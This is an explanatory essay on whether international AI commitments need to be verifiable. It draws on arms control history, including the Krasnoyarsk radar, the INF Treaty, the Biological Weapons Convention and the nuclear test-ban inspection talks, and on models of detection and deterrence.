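# Must International Commitments on AI Be Verifiable?

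## What it means to verify an international commitment

An international commitment is a promise a state makes to other states. It may be legally binding, as a treaty is, or political, as a joint declaration usually is. Governments have promised to cap their nuclear missiles, protect their own citizens' rights and cut greenhouse gas emissions, and they check on one another in very different ways. To check limits on missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union came to rely on satellite photographs, data exchanges and visits by each other's inspectors. Under human rights and climate treaties, states mostly report on themselves and others review the reports.

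Governments now face the same choice with artificial intelligence. Some proposals would set a compute threshold and apply a rule to any AI model trained with more computation than that. Others address diffuse AI risk, which is harm that accumulates from many separate, usually permitted, uses of AI rather than from any single act. In either case, a government would want to know how to tell whether other governments were keeping their word.

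Most of the vocabulary for discussing verification comes from nuclear diplomacy. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) traces the first formal proposal for inspections to the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly, in January 1946. The resolution did not specify where inspectors could go or how deeply they could look.

### From evidence to response

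Everyday speech tends to treat as one the four steps between a suspicious event and its consequences. Monitoring is collecting information about what a party does. Verification is using that information to judge whether the party is keeping its commitment. A government or treaty body then makes the political judgement to declare a violation. The response is whatever the other parties do about it.

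Sources define verification differently. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a London research centre, includes information gathering in its definition. Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, keeps monitoring separate and reserves "verification" for a judgement at the political level. A further distinction, between the analysts' finding and their government's decision to accuse, is useful in practice because the decision does not always match the finding.

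*Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) reconstructs two cases that show how monitoring, verification and political judgement differ. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to guide interceptors over its own territory. In the early 1980s, US monitoring detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Verification required only comparing the site with the treaty text, since the radar stood deep inland. The political judgement followed in 1983 and 1984, when Washington raised the matter in the two countries' joint commission and then accused Moscow in a public report. Moscow replied that the radar tracked objects in space. The United States stayed in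 the treaty, demanded that the radar come down, and warned that the Senate would be unlikely to approve the next arms treaty while it stood. In September 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it.

The radar had little military value, but a Russian missile of the 2000s that had much more drew no accusation. START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, barred both sides from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia flight-tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf think this would normally count as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it otherwise could not have. The United States apparently decided not to pursue it. Instead, the treaty's commission agreed that a red-painted box on the front of the missile's container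 would distinguish the new type from the old.

Inspectors do not decide whether a state has complied with an agreement. Ifft notes that inspection teams under US–Soviet treaties could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly because a judgement might need information from other sources. Inspectors' role is similarly limited when an international agency does the checking. A panel of government experts, whose report appears in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), left the states that are parties to an agreement ultimately responsible for assessing compliance.

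Even a well-supported accusation does not guarantee a response. In 1993 the United States took satellite images to the UN Security Council to support its charge that North Korea was breaking its nuclear obligations. According to UNIDIR and VERTIC, the Council did not act on the charge, and four governments dealt with the matter among themselves.

### What each tool can show

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) divides verification methods into unilateral ones, which need no help from the state being checked, and cooperative ones, in which that state tries to demonstrate its compliance.

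To verify a commitment without the other side's cooperation, a state relies mainly on national technical means: its own satellites, sensors and intelligence. Satellite images can reveal missile silos, new construction and large movements of equipment. They reveal much less about underground facilities or small activities inside large building complexes, and a state can also schedule forbidden work for the night. Some treaties make satellite monitoring easier. Under START, each side had to open the roofs of its missile silos on request so that the other could count the missiles from space.

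Parties can also own remote sensors jointly. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for a network of 337 facilities to detect seismic waves, radioactive particles, and sound in the oceans and the air. Such a network is suited to detecting acts with a strong physical signature, such as nuclear explosions. It gives little evidence of preparations for a test, but Ifft reports that the negotiators explicitly left preparations outside the ban.

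A declaration is a party's own statement of what it has and where, such as the number and type of launchers at each base. Alone, it shows only what the party is willing to state, but it gives inspectors a baseline. An inspector who finds five launchers at a base where the party declared three has found a discrepancy, which the count alone would not reveal.

On-site inspection gives foreign or international inspectors access to the places where a violation could occur. Routine visits are scheduled, while challenge inspections respond to a suspected violation and are politically charged for that reason. Inspectors can look inside buildings, take measurements and collect samples, but only at the sites they reach and on the days they are there. Host governments also restrict what they see. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of land-based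 missiles, inspectors could X-ray a missile canister to identify the type inside, but only at a resolution too coarse to reveal the design. An agency can often establish that a state has broken a rule, but these limits mean it can seldom certify that a state has complied, since a violation may have occurred at a site nobody visited.

Self-reporting is a state's own account of how it has carried out a commitment. It differs from a declaration in an arms treaty mainly in that there may be no follow-up. Since 1991 the UN has invited its members to report their imports and exports of tanks, warships and other heavy weapons to a public register each year. When UNIDIR and VERTIC described the register, 147 states had reported at least once, and nobody had a mandate to check the figures. Readers could still check some of them by comparing one country's reported exports with another's reported imports.

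In peer review, other states, or experts they appoint, examine a state's report or its conduct. Reviewers can find gaps and contradictions and press a government to explain itself. They will usually miss anything that neither the government nor an outsider has recorded, so peer review depends heavily on independent information. For the treaty banning landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations provides this information through Landmine Monitor, sending researchers' findings on every country to the parties each year. Peer review is also one half of "pledge and review", in which each state sets its own target and others review its progress.

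Verifiability is how far other parties can determine whether a state is keeping a commitment. It is a matter of degree, because every tool leaves something out. The effort that negotiators put into checking also varies. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification provisions, using six features such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections happen automatically. START scored highest, at about 59. The INF Treaty scored 54, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no agreed inspection system, scored 19. The researchers chose the weights themselves, but the spread is wide enough to remain after some changes to them. The scores measure what negotiators wrote into a treaty, not how likely cheating is to be caught. Adequate verification is the level of assurance that a government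 decides is enough. In arms control, that has usually meant detecting a significant violation in time to respond.

### Two kinds of nuclear verification

People who look to nuclear history for lessons about AI often have two different things in mind: checks within a state and checks between states. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) separates the two.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows countries without nuclear weapons to have reactors and fuel, but they must place all their peaceful nuclear material under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each country declares what it holds, and IAEA inspectors working inside the country compare the declaration with measurements, seals and cameras. The safeguards are meant to detect in good time whether anyone has diverted enough material from civilian use to matter for a weapon.

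When rival states agree to limits, each wants to check whether the other is observing them. The methods vary widely. The INF Treaty let inspectors into missile bases, while the ABM Treaty relied on national technical means alone. The treaties between Washington and Moscow had no independent verification agency. Each side analysed the evidence and drew its own conclusions, and a joint commission met to discuss doubtful cases. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

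Panda and McKeon observe that writers on AI often switch freely between the two, and usually take the IAEA as their model for monitoring the computing power used to train or run AI systems inside a country. But auditing declared civilian data centres would not by itself reveal to one rival what another was computing at a military site.

### Limits, procedures and results

What counts as evidence depends on what a state has promised. Some commitments limit an object or an act. START, for instance, capped each side at 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. To verify a cap, the other side needs a count of the whole force, because no single missile is illegal. A total ban is easier to verify, since one missile anywhere proves a violation. Negotiators can make a cap easier to verify by requiring a unique tag on each permitted item, as UNIDIR and VERTIC explain. Inspectors then need only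 spot checks, because any missile without a tag is a violation.

Other commitments require states to follow a procedure. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American states undertook to announce military manoeuvres of 25,000 or more troops at least 21 days ahead. The Act allowed the manoeuvres themselves. A dated notice is enough to show that a state performed the duty on one occasion. Showing a breach takes evidence that an unannounced exercise happened and was large enough to require notice, and the notices a state did give can't provide that evidence.

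A state can also promise a result. The handbook's example is an army of 35,000 that must shrink by 10 per cent a year for five years. Verifying this takes a baseline that all parties accept and later counts made in the same way. The wording must also make clear whether each cut is a tenth of the original army, which would leave 17,500 soldiers after five years, or a tenth of the previous year's army, which would leave about 20,700. Emissions targets have the same structure, with the added difficulty that a recession or a mild winter can change emissions without any decision by the government.

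A commitment on AI could be a ban on training models above a compute threshold, a duty to test models before release, or a target for reducing fraud that uses AI.

### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance means doing what the agreement says, while effectiveness means changing conduct or outcomes compared with having no agreement. Suppose the government with 35,000 soldiers had already decided to keep only 17,500 to save money. It signs the treaty, makes every cut on time and opens its barracks to inspectors, who confirm the numbers. It has complied fully, but the treaty caused none of the cuts. Suppose also that a neighbour had meant to keep all 35,000 of its soldiers, but signs the treaty and cuts to 19,000. The neighbour is in breach, even though the treaty may have greatly reduced its army.

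The ABM Treaty's limits largely ratified choices that the United States and the Soviet Union would probably have made without it. By 1972, according to Podvig and Woolf, both had concluded that missile defences were expensive and of limited use. The US Senate had nearly cut off funding, and the Soviet Union had already curtailed its programme. The treaty may still have had another effect, since both governments apparently valued the predictability that such limits gave them. Even large reductions don't show that a treaty caused them. START cut the number of warheads on long-range missiles and bombers by almost half, but most experts hold that relations between the two countries had improved first and made the treaty possible. Inspectors can count the warheads that exist, but even with good inspections, the number that would have existed without the treaty has to be inferred.

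Two positions on whether AI commitments must be verifiable follow from different views of what makes a commitment worth having. The first is that states should accept limits on AI only where each can check that the others keep them. This is in line with the 1988 UN principle, quoted in *Principles of Verification* (Hinderstein, 2003), that verification is "an essential element" of every arms limitation agreement. The second is that states should also make commitments they cannot fully verify and rely on self-reporting and peer review to influence one another's conduct. The UN's expert panel left room for this position by suggesting that states might proceed by "other appropriate means" where confident verification is not possible.

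## The argument that only verifiable limits are worth negotiating

Governments that insist on checking are guarding against a rival that signs an agreement, cheats in secret and comes out ahead. Their argument has four premises:

1. A party gains by cheating while the others comply.
2. It will cheat if it expects to get away with it.
3. When the others detect cheating, they respond in a way that takes the gain away.
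4. A limit that nobody can verify is worse than no limit, because it binds the open and honest party and gives that party false confidence.

The argument that only verifiable limits are worth negotiating assumes that cheating brings a gain, that other parties would respond to a violation, and that an unverified limit leaves an honest party no better off than no limit. A government that rejects only the first assumption would conclude that verification is unnecessary. One that rejects only the second would conclude that verification is pointless, because inspected treaties would be no safer than uninspected ones. One that rejects only the third would see a reason for an honest party to sign an unverified limit.

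### Iklé's question

Around 1960, the American debate over a nuclear test ban was mostly about how to detect secret explosions. But Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation strategist who later ran the US government's arms control agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection would not deter a government unless it feared consequences that outweighed its gains. His January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*, "After Detection—What?", made the point famous. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes the article's warning that a violator may expect to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

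Iklé considered the possible reactions to a violation and found most of them weak. World opinion would not hurt a violator for long, because people forget. The injured government might not want to spoil its other dealings with the violator. Economic sanctions would worry a cautious government more than an adventurous one, and Iklé doubted that they would work without military measures behind them.

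Iklé divided military responses to a violation into two kinds. In a "restorative" response, the injured side rebuilds whatever it gave up under the treaty. The violator ends up roughly where it would have been without an agreement, so it loses little by trying to gain an advantage. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In a "punitive" response, the injured side takes the violation as evidence of aggressive intent and arms beyond the level it would otherwise have chosen. This deters better, but the injured side has to pay for the weapons and accept the risk of an arms race, which Iklé called a "double sacrifice". Roberts reads Iklé's article as clearly pessimistic about whether governments would make that sacrifice.

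### How likely detection has to be

A short calculation shows how detection and response work together. Suppose a government would gain G by cheating undetected, and would lose L if the others caught it and responded. Both amounts are measured against simply complying. If the chance of detection is p, cheating brings (1 − p)G − pL on average, while complying brings zero. The government does at least as well by complying when

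p ≥ G / (G + L).

| Gain from cheating (G) | Loss if caught (L) | Chance of detection needed | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | Starting case |
| 3 | 9 | 0.25 | The response is harsher |
| 90 | 10 | 0.90 | The prize is much larger |
| 0 or less | any | none | Cheating no longer pays |

Raising the loss from 1 to 9 changes the premise about the response, and a treaty can then work with much weaker inspection. The other premise is that a government gains by cheating. A government with nothing to gain complies even without inspection. But a weapon that could decide a war might offer a gain of 90, and the required chance of detection is then nine in ten even with a loss of 10.

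The inequality also shows a weakness in the usual argument. If a response only takes away the violator's gain, as Iklé's restorative measures do, then L is zero and cheating is still worth trying unless detection is certain (p = 1). To deter cheating, the response must leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. Ending the treaty is sometimes enough, because the violator also loses whatever the treaty was worth to it.

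Lippitz and Strait (1989) developed a fuller version in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, written at Lawrence Livermore, a US weapons laboratory. They studied the short-notice challenge inspections that the United States then wanted in START. Their model allows for false accusations. A government that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply, so deterring it from cheating requires a higher chance of detection. If G is 3 and L is 9, a one-in-ten chance that an innocent party is falsely accused, with a loss of 10, raises the required chance of detection from 0.25 to 0.33. An inspector who treats every ambiguous photograph as evidence of a violation can therefore weaken deterrence.

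In the same model, p is the chance that a violation is detected and draws a response, since evidence that nobody acts on does little to deter a cheat. If monitoring catches nine violations in ten but governments act on only a quarter of those, p is 0.225, just below the 0.25 that this case requires.

Inspection can deter cheating without finding anything, because a country that expects inspectors has to hide its weapons, and hiding them is expensive. This applies even if the country can stop any inspection from catching it in the act, as Lippitz and Strait wrote that Americans expected the Soviet Union to do. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, adds that concealment may make the cheating country less sure that the weapons will work when needed. If hiding them costs 1 whether or not anyone finds them, the chance of detection needed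 to deter cheating in the same case falls from 0.25 to about 0.17.

Nobody can measure G or L for a real treaty, and the people deciding may disagree about both. The premise that a party cheats whenever it expects to get away with it also assumes that a government is a single actor weighing only its own advantage, when lawyers, habits and scruples can influence its decisions too. The inequality helps identify what would have to change for a limit to hold, but it doesn't reliably predict what a particular government will do.

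### "Adequate", "effective" and the Senate

In the 1970s, American officials turned the argument into the standard of adequate verification, which they applied in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). According to Woolf, they wanted to be highly confident of detecting violations that mattered militarily, and set aside other violations.

The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper written for a mock Senate hearing at Ohio State University, defended the standard. It argued that almost any agreement would collapse under mutual suspicion without verification, but that the purpose of checking was to secure the treaty's benefits, not "to win technical, legal points". The paper also estimated the chance of catching a secret missile programme, which the United States could watch for at the development, testing, production and deployment stages. With a 50 per cent chance of detection at each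 stage, it would miss all four only 6 per cent of the time. That implies a p of about 0.94, enough to deter even when G is 90 and L is 10. But the calculation assumes that the four chances are independent. A state that is good at hiding a factory may also be good at hiding tests, in which case p is lower.

The Reagan administration thought the SALT standard too weak. Woolf reports that its officials believed the Soviet Union had shown it might violate treaty provisions even without gaining a military advantage, and that letting this pass was politically damaging. They asked for "effective" verification, which would also catch lesser violations. Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, interpreted the change as an emphasis on on-site inspection. Edward Rowny, who negotiated on strategic arms for Reagan, recalled in an interview with the U.S.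 Army Corps of Engineers that the president would enter only verifiable agreements. Reagan's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, since published by the U.S. State Department, also made compliance with old agreements an "essential prerequisite" for new ones.

In Senate testimony, the two standards were much the same. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, testified for the INF Treaty in 1988 in terms that SALT officials could also have used. In a passage that Woolf quotes, Nitze said he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not keep a militarily meaningful force in the field without the United States getting some indication of it.

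A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, so just over a third of senators can block it. In *The START Proposal*, also written for Congress, Lowenthal (1982) concluded from the hearings on the 1979 SALT II treaty that any later agreement would need adequate verification for political as well as security reasons. The Senate never voted on SALT II. Dewey held that doubts about verification had helped to doom it, though the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had also destroyed support for it. According to *The Foreign Service Journal* (2009), US law has since required a president who submits an arms treaty to include a formal assessment of its verification, signed by the secretary of state. An American negotiator may therefore need inspections to win votes at home, even where the other side has little to gain by cheating.

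A requirement that limits be verifiable is easy to abuse. A 1985 study published by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observed that nobody could tell how far demands for verification came from a wish for lasting agreements. Such demands were also a convenient way to block agreement on weapons that a government did not really want to limit.

The requirement also influences what negotiators limit. Both Dewey and Lowenthal attribute SALT's focus on launchers partly to the fact that satellites could count them. Missiles inside silos, and the warheads on them, were much harder to count. The limit on launchers was verifiable, but it did not stop both superpowers from then putting more warheads on the missiles they were allowed to keep.

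### When an unverified limit is worse than none

The premise about honest parties is persuasive in large part because open and closed societies differ. Dewey argued that Moscow could learn whether the United States was complying by following its newspapers and congressional hearings, while Washington had no comparable sources. *The Foreign Service Journal* piece adds that a government that wrongly believes a treaty has removed a threat is unlikely to develop other defences against it, and that the lack of detection may tempt the other side to cheat. This view still has advocates. The foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) describes a century in which Americans trusted others to keep agreements "righteously", which predictably disadvantaged the United States.

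An unverified treaty can be worse than none, but it need not be. Suppose an arms race does a country 2 units of harm, complying while its rival secretly cheats does it 8, and mutual compliance does it none. The unverified treaty is then better than no treaty as long as the chance that the rival will cheat is below one in four. A country that keeps the means to rearm quickly might suffer only 4 units of harm if the rival cheats, and could then accept a risk of up to one in two. But if the rival is a very closed country, a government may have little basis for estimating the risk.

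A treaty that makes deeper cuts tends to need better verification, because the same hidden stock of weapons matters more when forces are smaller. Lowenthal described the problem of "break-out", in which one side secretly gathers enough extra weapons to upset the balance. For example, the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles, each tested with seven warheads but reportedly carrying three. Filling them all would have added 2,200 warheads. That was under 30 per cent of the roughly 7,500 warheads then on ballistic missiles, but 44 per cent of the 5,000 that Reagan proposed as a ceiling.

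### The Geneva Protocol

In the 1925 Geneva Protocol, governments agreed not to use poison gas or bacteriological weapons in war, but they created no inspectorate. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that before ratifying, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the ban would cease to bind if any country broke it. A country that broke the ban therefore risked retaliation in kind, and governments could keep stocks for that purpose because the Protocol banned only the use of these weapons.

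This mostly fits the argument for verification. A large gas attack on a modern army is hard to hide from its victims, so p was high even without inspectors, and the expected retaliation made L large. The European armies of the Second World War had gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield. The ban was much less effective where the victim could not retaliate in kind. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s.

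Lamberth and Scharre cite broader evidence from political scientist James Morrow, who studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and Morrow concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare," although democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying after an opponent had broken a rule because of their domestic institutions. Not every government, then, decides by the inequality alone.

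But victims cannot always prove what happened to them. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts recalls that Washington failed to win support for the charge, and that many of its friends concluded they could not trust American evidence. The wars were remote and the victims had few laboratories. Battlefield use is easy to detect only when someone others trust can examine it.

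### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further than the Geneva Protocol and banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. A state can break these rules inside its own laboratories, where there are no victims to report it, but the Convention, like the Protocol, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax from a military plant at Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

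No case better supports the premise that a party cheats when it expects to get away with it. There is weaker support for the idea that the treaty left honest parties worse off. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the Convention, so the treaty did not require the United States to give up anything it had planned to keep. If the treaty did harm, it did so by creating false confidence, since Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme only after Soviet scientists began to defect in 1989. Roberts describes a process that the United States, Britain and Russia later set up to bring Russia into full compliance, but still lists lingering concerns about Russia in 2001.

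Inspection would have been hard in any case. The Convention allows defensive research, and Roberts calls the line between permitted and prohibited work "murky". In the 1990s, the parties began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing partly that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and partly that they could expose defence and company secrets. In effect, it applied the point about false confidence to verification itself, treating weak inspection as worse than none. The Convention stayed in force without the proposed declarations or visits.

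The subject came up again unexpectedly in September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025) urged the Convention's parties to stop analysing the proposal's details and use the political opening, in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*.

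According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on a blog about biological and chemical weapons, the White House released no plan and the US delegation submitted no working paper to the Convention's meetings that December. At a lunchtime event in Geneva, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, listed ways AI might help, such as filling in the forms with which states report on their activities, flagging worrying research and screening DNA orders. Verification came up at the end, with no link to AI. The parties' annual meeting that week lasted one day because Russia blocked its agenda. A working group considering a new body on compliance and verification had failed to finish its report and put the work off to 2026. In December 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the group that the Convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according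 to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Guterres thought the treaty had nonetheless helped to prevent a biological catastrophe for more than 50 years.

### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground missiles, and take short-range nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked Moscow to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added more in January 1992. The pledges covered thousands of weapons, without a treaty text or inspectors. START, which had full verification, had taken nine years to negotiate.

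The premise that states gain by cheating was at its weakest here, because each side had little reason to secretly keep the weapons it had said it would withdraw. The Warsaw Pact had just dissolved, so the United States had little use for nuclear shells that could reach only into eastern Germany or Czechoslovakia. After the attempted coup in Moscow that August, both presidents had reason to want Soviet weapons moved from scattered depots to central control. Each side could also reverse its own withdrawal if the other did not follow.

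The pledges brought large cuts quickly, but without verification, the two sides had no shared account of what was left. They never agreed on how many weapons the Soviet Union had at the start, so nobody outside Russia can say how many it destroyed. American officials later said that Russia had not kept all of its pledges, and by American estimates, it has far more short-range weapons than the United States.

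Eleven years later, the George W. Bush administration defended another unverified agreement on similar grounds. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia agreed to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each by the end of 2012. Woolf explains that the treaty did not define which warheads counted, so each side declared its own figure and neither could check the other's. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that neither side had "an interest in evading" terms that only codified reductions both had already announced. He added that the United States would cut its forces whatever Russia did. By his account, G was about zero and verification was unnecessary, but the treaty may also have changed very little.

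### The INF Treaty

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the INF Treaty provided for verification. Inspectors checked the missiles that each side declared, and permanent teams watched the gates of one assembly plant in each country. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's inspection, although Dewey had predicted in August 1987, before the text was final, that the treaty's provisions were unlikely to be verifiable with confidence.

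The right to inspect sites connected with the old missiles ran out in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a new ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. American officials pressed the case for years, imposed sanctions on two Russian companies and began work on a missile of their own. Russia kept its missile, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

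Washington learned of the missile from its own intelligence, so the treaty did not fail for lack of detection, and more inspection might not have saved it. The response was too weak to make Russia give the missile up. The final step, withdrawal, was restorative in Iklé's sense, since it gave the United States back its freedom to build the same kind of weapon. But Russia had little to fear from the treaty's end if it no longer valued the treaty.

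The Krasnoyarsk radar is a contrasting case. Dewey complained in 1987 that Moscow had faced almost no penalty for its violations, yet two years later it gave up the radar rather than put the next arms treaty at risk. L in the inequality was large because Moscow stood to lose that treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* returned to Iklé's question in light of the INF dispute and drew its lessons from Krasnoyarsk, Iraq, North Korea and the disarmament of Germany after Versailles.

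A response to a violation is harder to organise when an agreement has many parties because, as Roberts notes, the violation may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and East Asian states showed little interest in restoring Iraq's. When most members do not feel threatened, even excellent evidence of a violation may bring no response.

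Some analysts took this record as a case against arms control altogether. Woolf describes a view common in the 1970s and 1980s that the Soviet Union would cheat, the United States would detect it and do nothing, and so no amount of monitoring could make a treaty worth signing. Anyone who believes that detection seldom brings a response cannot consistently ask for verification as the remedy.

### The argument applied to AI

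The requirement that limits be verifiable has returned in proposals to slow the development of advanced AI, though some advocates state it more strongly than others. *AI needs trust*, which the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute published on 28 September 2026, argues that AI arms control "will fail" without the means to check compliance. If the parties cannot verify a cap on the computation used to train a new model, for example, the article says each has an incentive "to assume the worst of others and cheat in turn". It urges Australia, which has no leading AI laboratory to favour, to help build the verification tools.

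In this version, a country cheats because it fears that others already are. It might be content to keep to the cap if it knew that they were doing so too. Verification then serves mainly to reassure, and evidence too weak to stop a determined cheat may still be enough for that. If some countries want the lead for its own sake, reassurance will not stop them from cheating, and the more they stand to gain, the higher the chance of detection has to be.

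The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods, has drafted a complete treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues write that in a "low-trust environment" the parties "must have the means to verify compliance to their satisfaction", and they want the United States and China each to be able to do this independently.

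The danger that proponents describe complicates their premise that cheating pays. A government convinced that superhuman AI would kill everyone would expect to lose by building it in secret, so G, its gain from cheating, would be negative and verification unnecessary. But governments differ on how likely disaster is, and none can know what another believes. Verification is meant to guard against a government that thinks the risk is small and so may see an enormous benefit in cheating.

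Iklé could also assume that the injured side would still be able to rearm after it detected a violation. But if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, a penalty imposed after someone has built it would come too late for everyone. The other parties would have to detect a project while it was still under way and be able to stop it. The draft therefore provides for sanctions and, if necessary, for disrupting the project.

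Lamberth and Scharre make the narrower claim that states could prohibit some military uses of AI, provided that the rule is clear and states can verify one another's compliance. But they treat verification as one of several factors that affect whether an agreement is feasible, along with how simple it is and how many countries it needs. They also name treaties that succeeded without formal inspection, including the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, and observe that arms control works best for weapons that are not especially valuable. Such weapons have a small G in the inequality, whereas many governments expect advanced AI to be especially valuable.

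Harack and colleagues put the requirement even more cautiously, writing that an agreement's political feasibility "can hinge" on its verifiability, and that without verification states "may find" otherwise desirable deals out of reach. They compare this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain by cooperating but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. They cite the INF Treaty, which they think new ways of verifying missiles helped make possible. They present verification as widening the choice of agreements, which is compatible with signing some that nobody can fully check.

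## How much verification is enough, and what inspection costs the inspected

By early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had spent more than four years trying to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. Distant instruments could detect explosions in the air, in space or under water. But a small underground test could look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Western powers wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three visits a year. President Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, replied in April with a joint letter, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). They wrote that they had come down from about twenty visits to seven, and that the remaining gap "should not be impossible to resolve".

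The figure of twenty had a rough technical basis. According to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, American officials wanted to sample a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year. Suppose that inspectors chose among 100 tremors at random. Their chance of visiting the site of at least one hidden test would be:

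| Inspections a year | If one tremor is a test | If ten tremors are tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

Real inspectors would improve these odds by going to the most suspicious tremors first, though they might also reach the right place and find no proof. Seven visits are better than three, but the ban does not become verifiable at any particular number. The inequality in the previous section implies that a 27 per cent chance of detection could deter a government with a lot to lose, while 53 per cent might not deter one with little to lose.

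The number of inspections the United States wanted kept changing. Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), written in December 1962, put the American request at eight to ten, down from twelve to twenty. William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, thought six would be enough when official policy was still ten, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the File*. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy would have considered five. The two sides also disagreed about what the Americans had offered. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes two conversations, held without an interpreter, after which Soviet officials believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean would accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev therefore thought he was accepting an American offer.

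Khrushchev also disliked the visits. Kennedy offered precautions to keep inspectors from spying on the way to a site, but Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In July 1963 he withdrew even his offer of three visits. The three governments then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors. The treaty ended fallout from the superpowers' atmospheric tests, but underground testing became routine.

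### Who decides what is adequate

Political scientist Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification*, the main history of these disputes, follows the test-ban talks from the Eisenhower to the Clinton administration. Gallagher's earlier dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), found existing theories inadequate because they did not treat judging a rival's cooperation as a political problem in itself. People in each capital use arguments about verification to get the outcome they want. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay by the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, concludes from this history that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable standards but does not reduce it to one.

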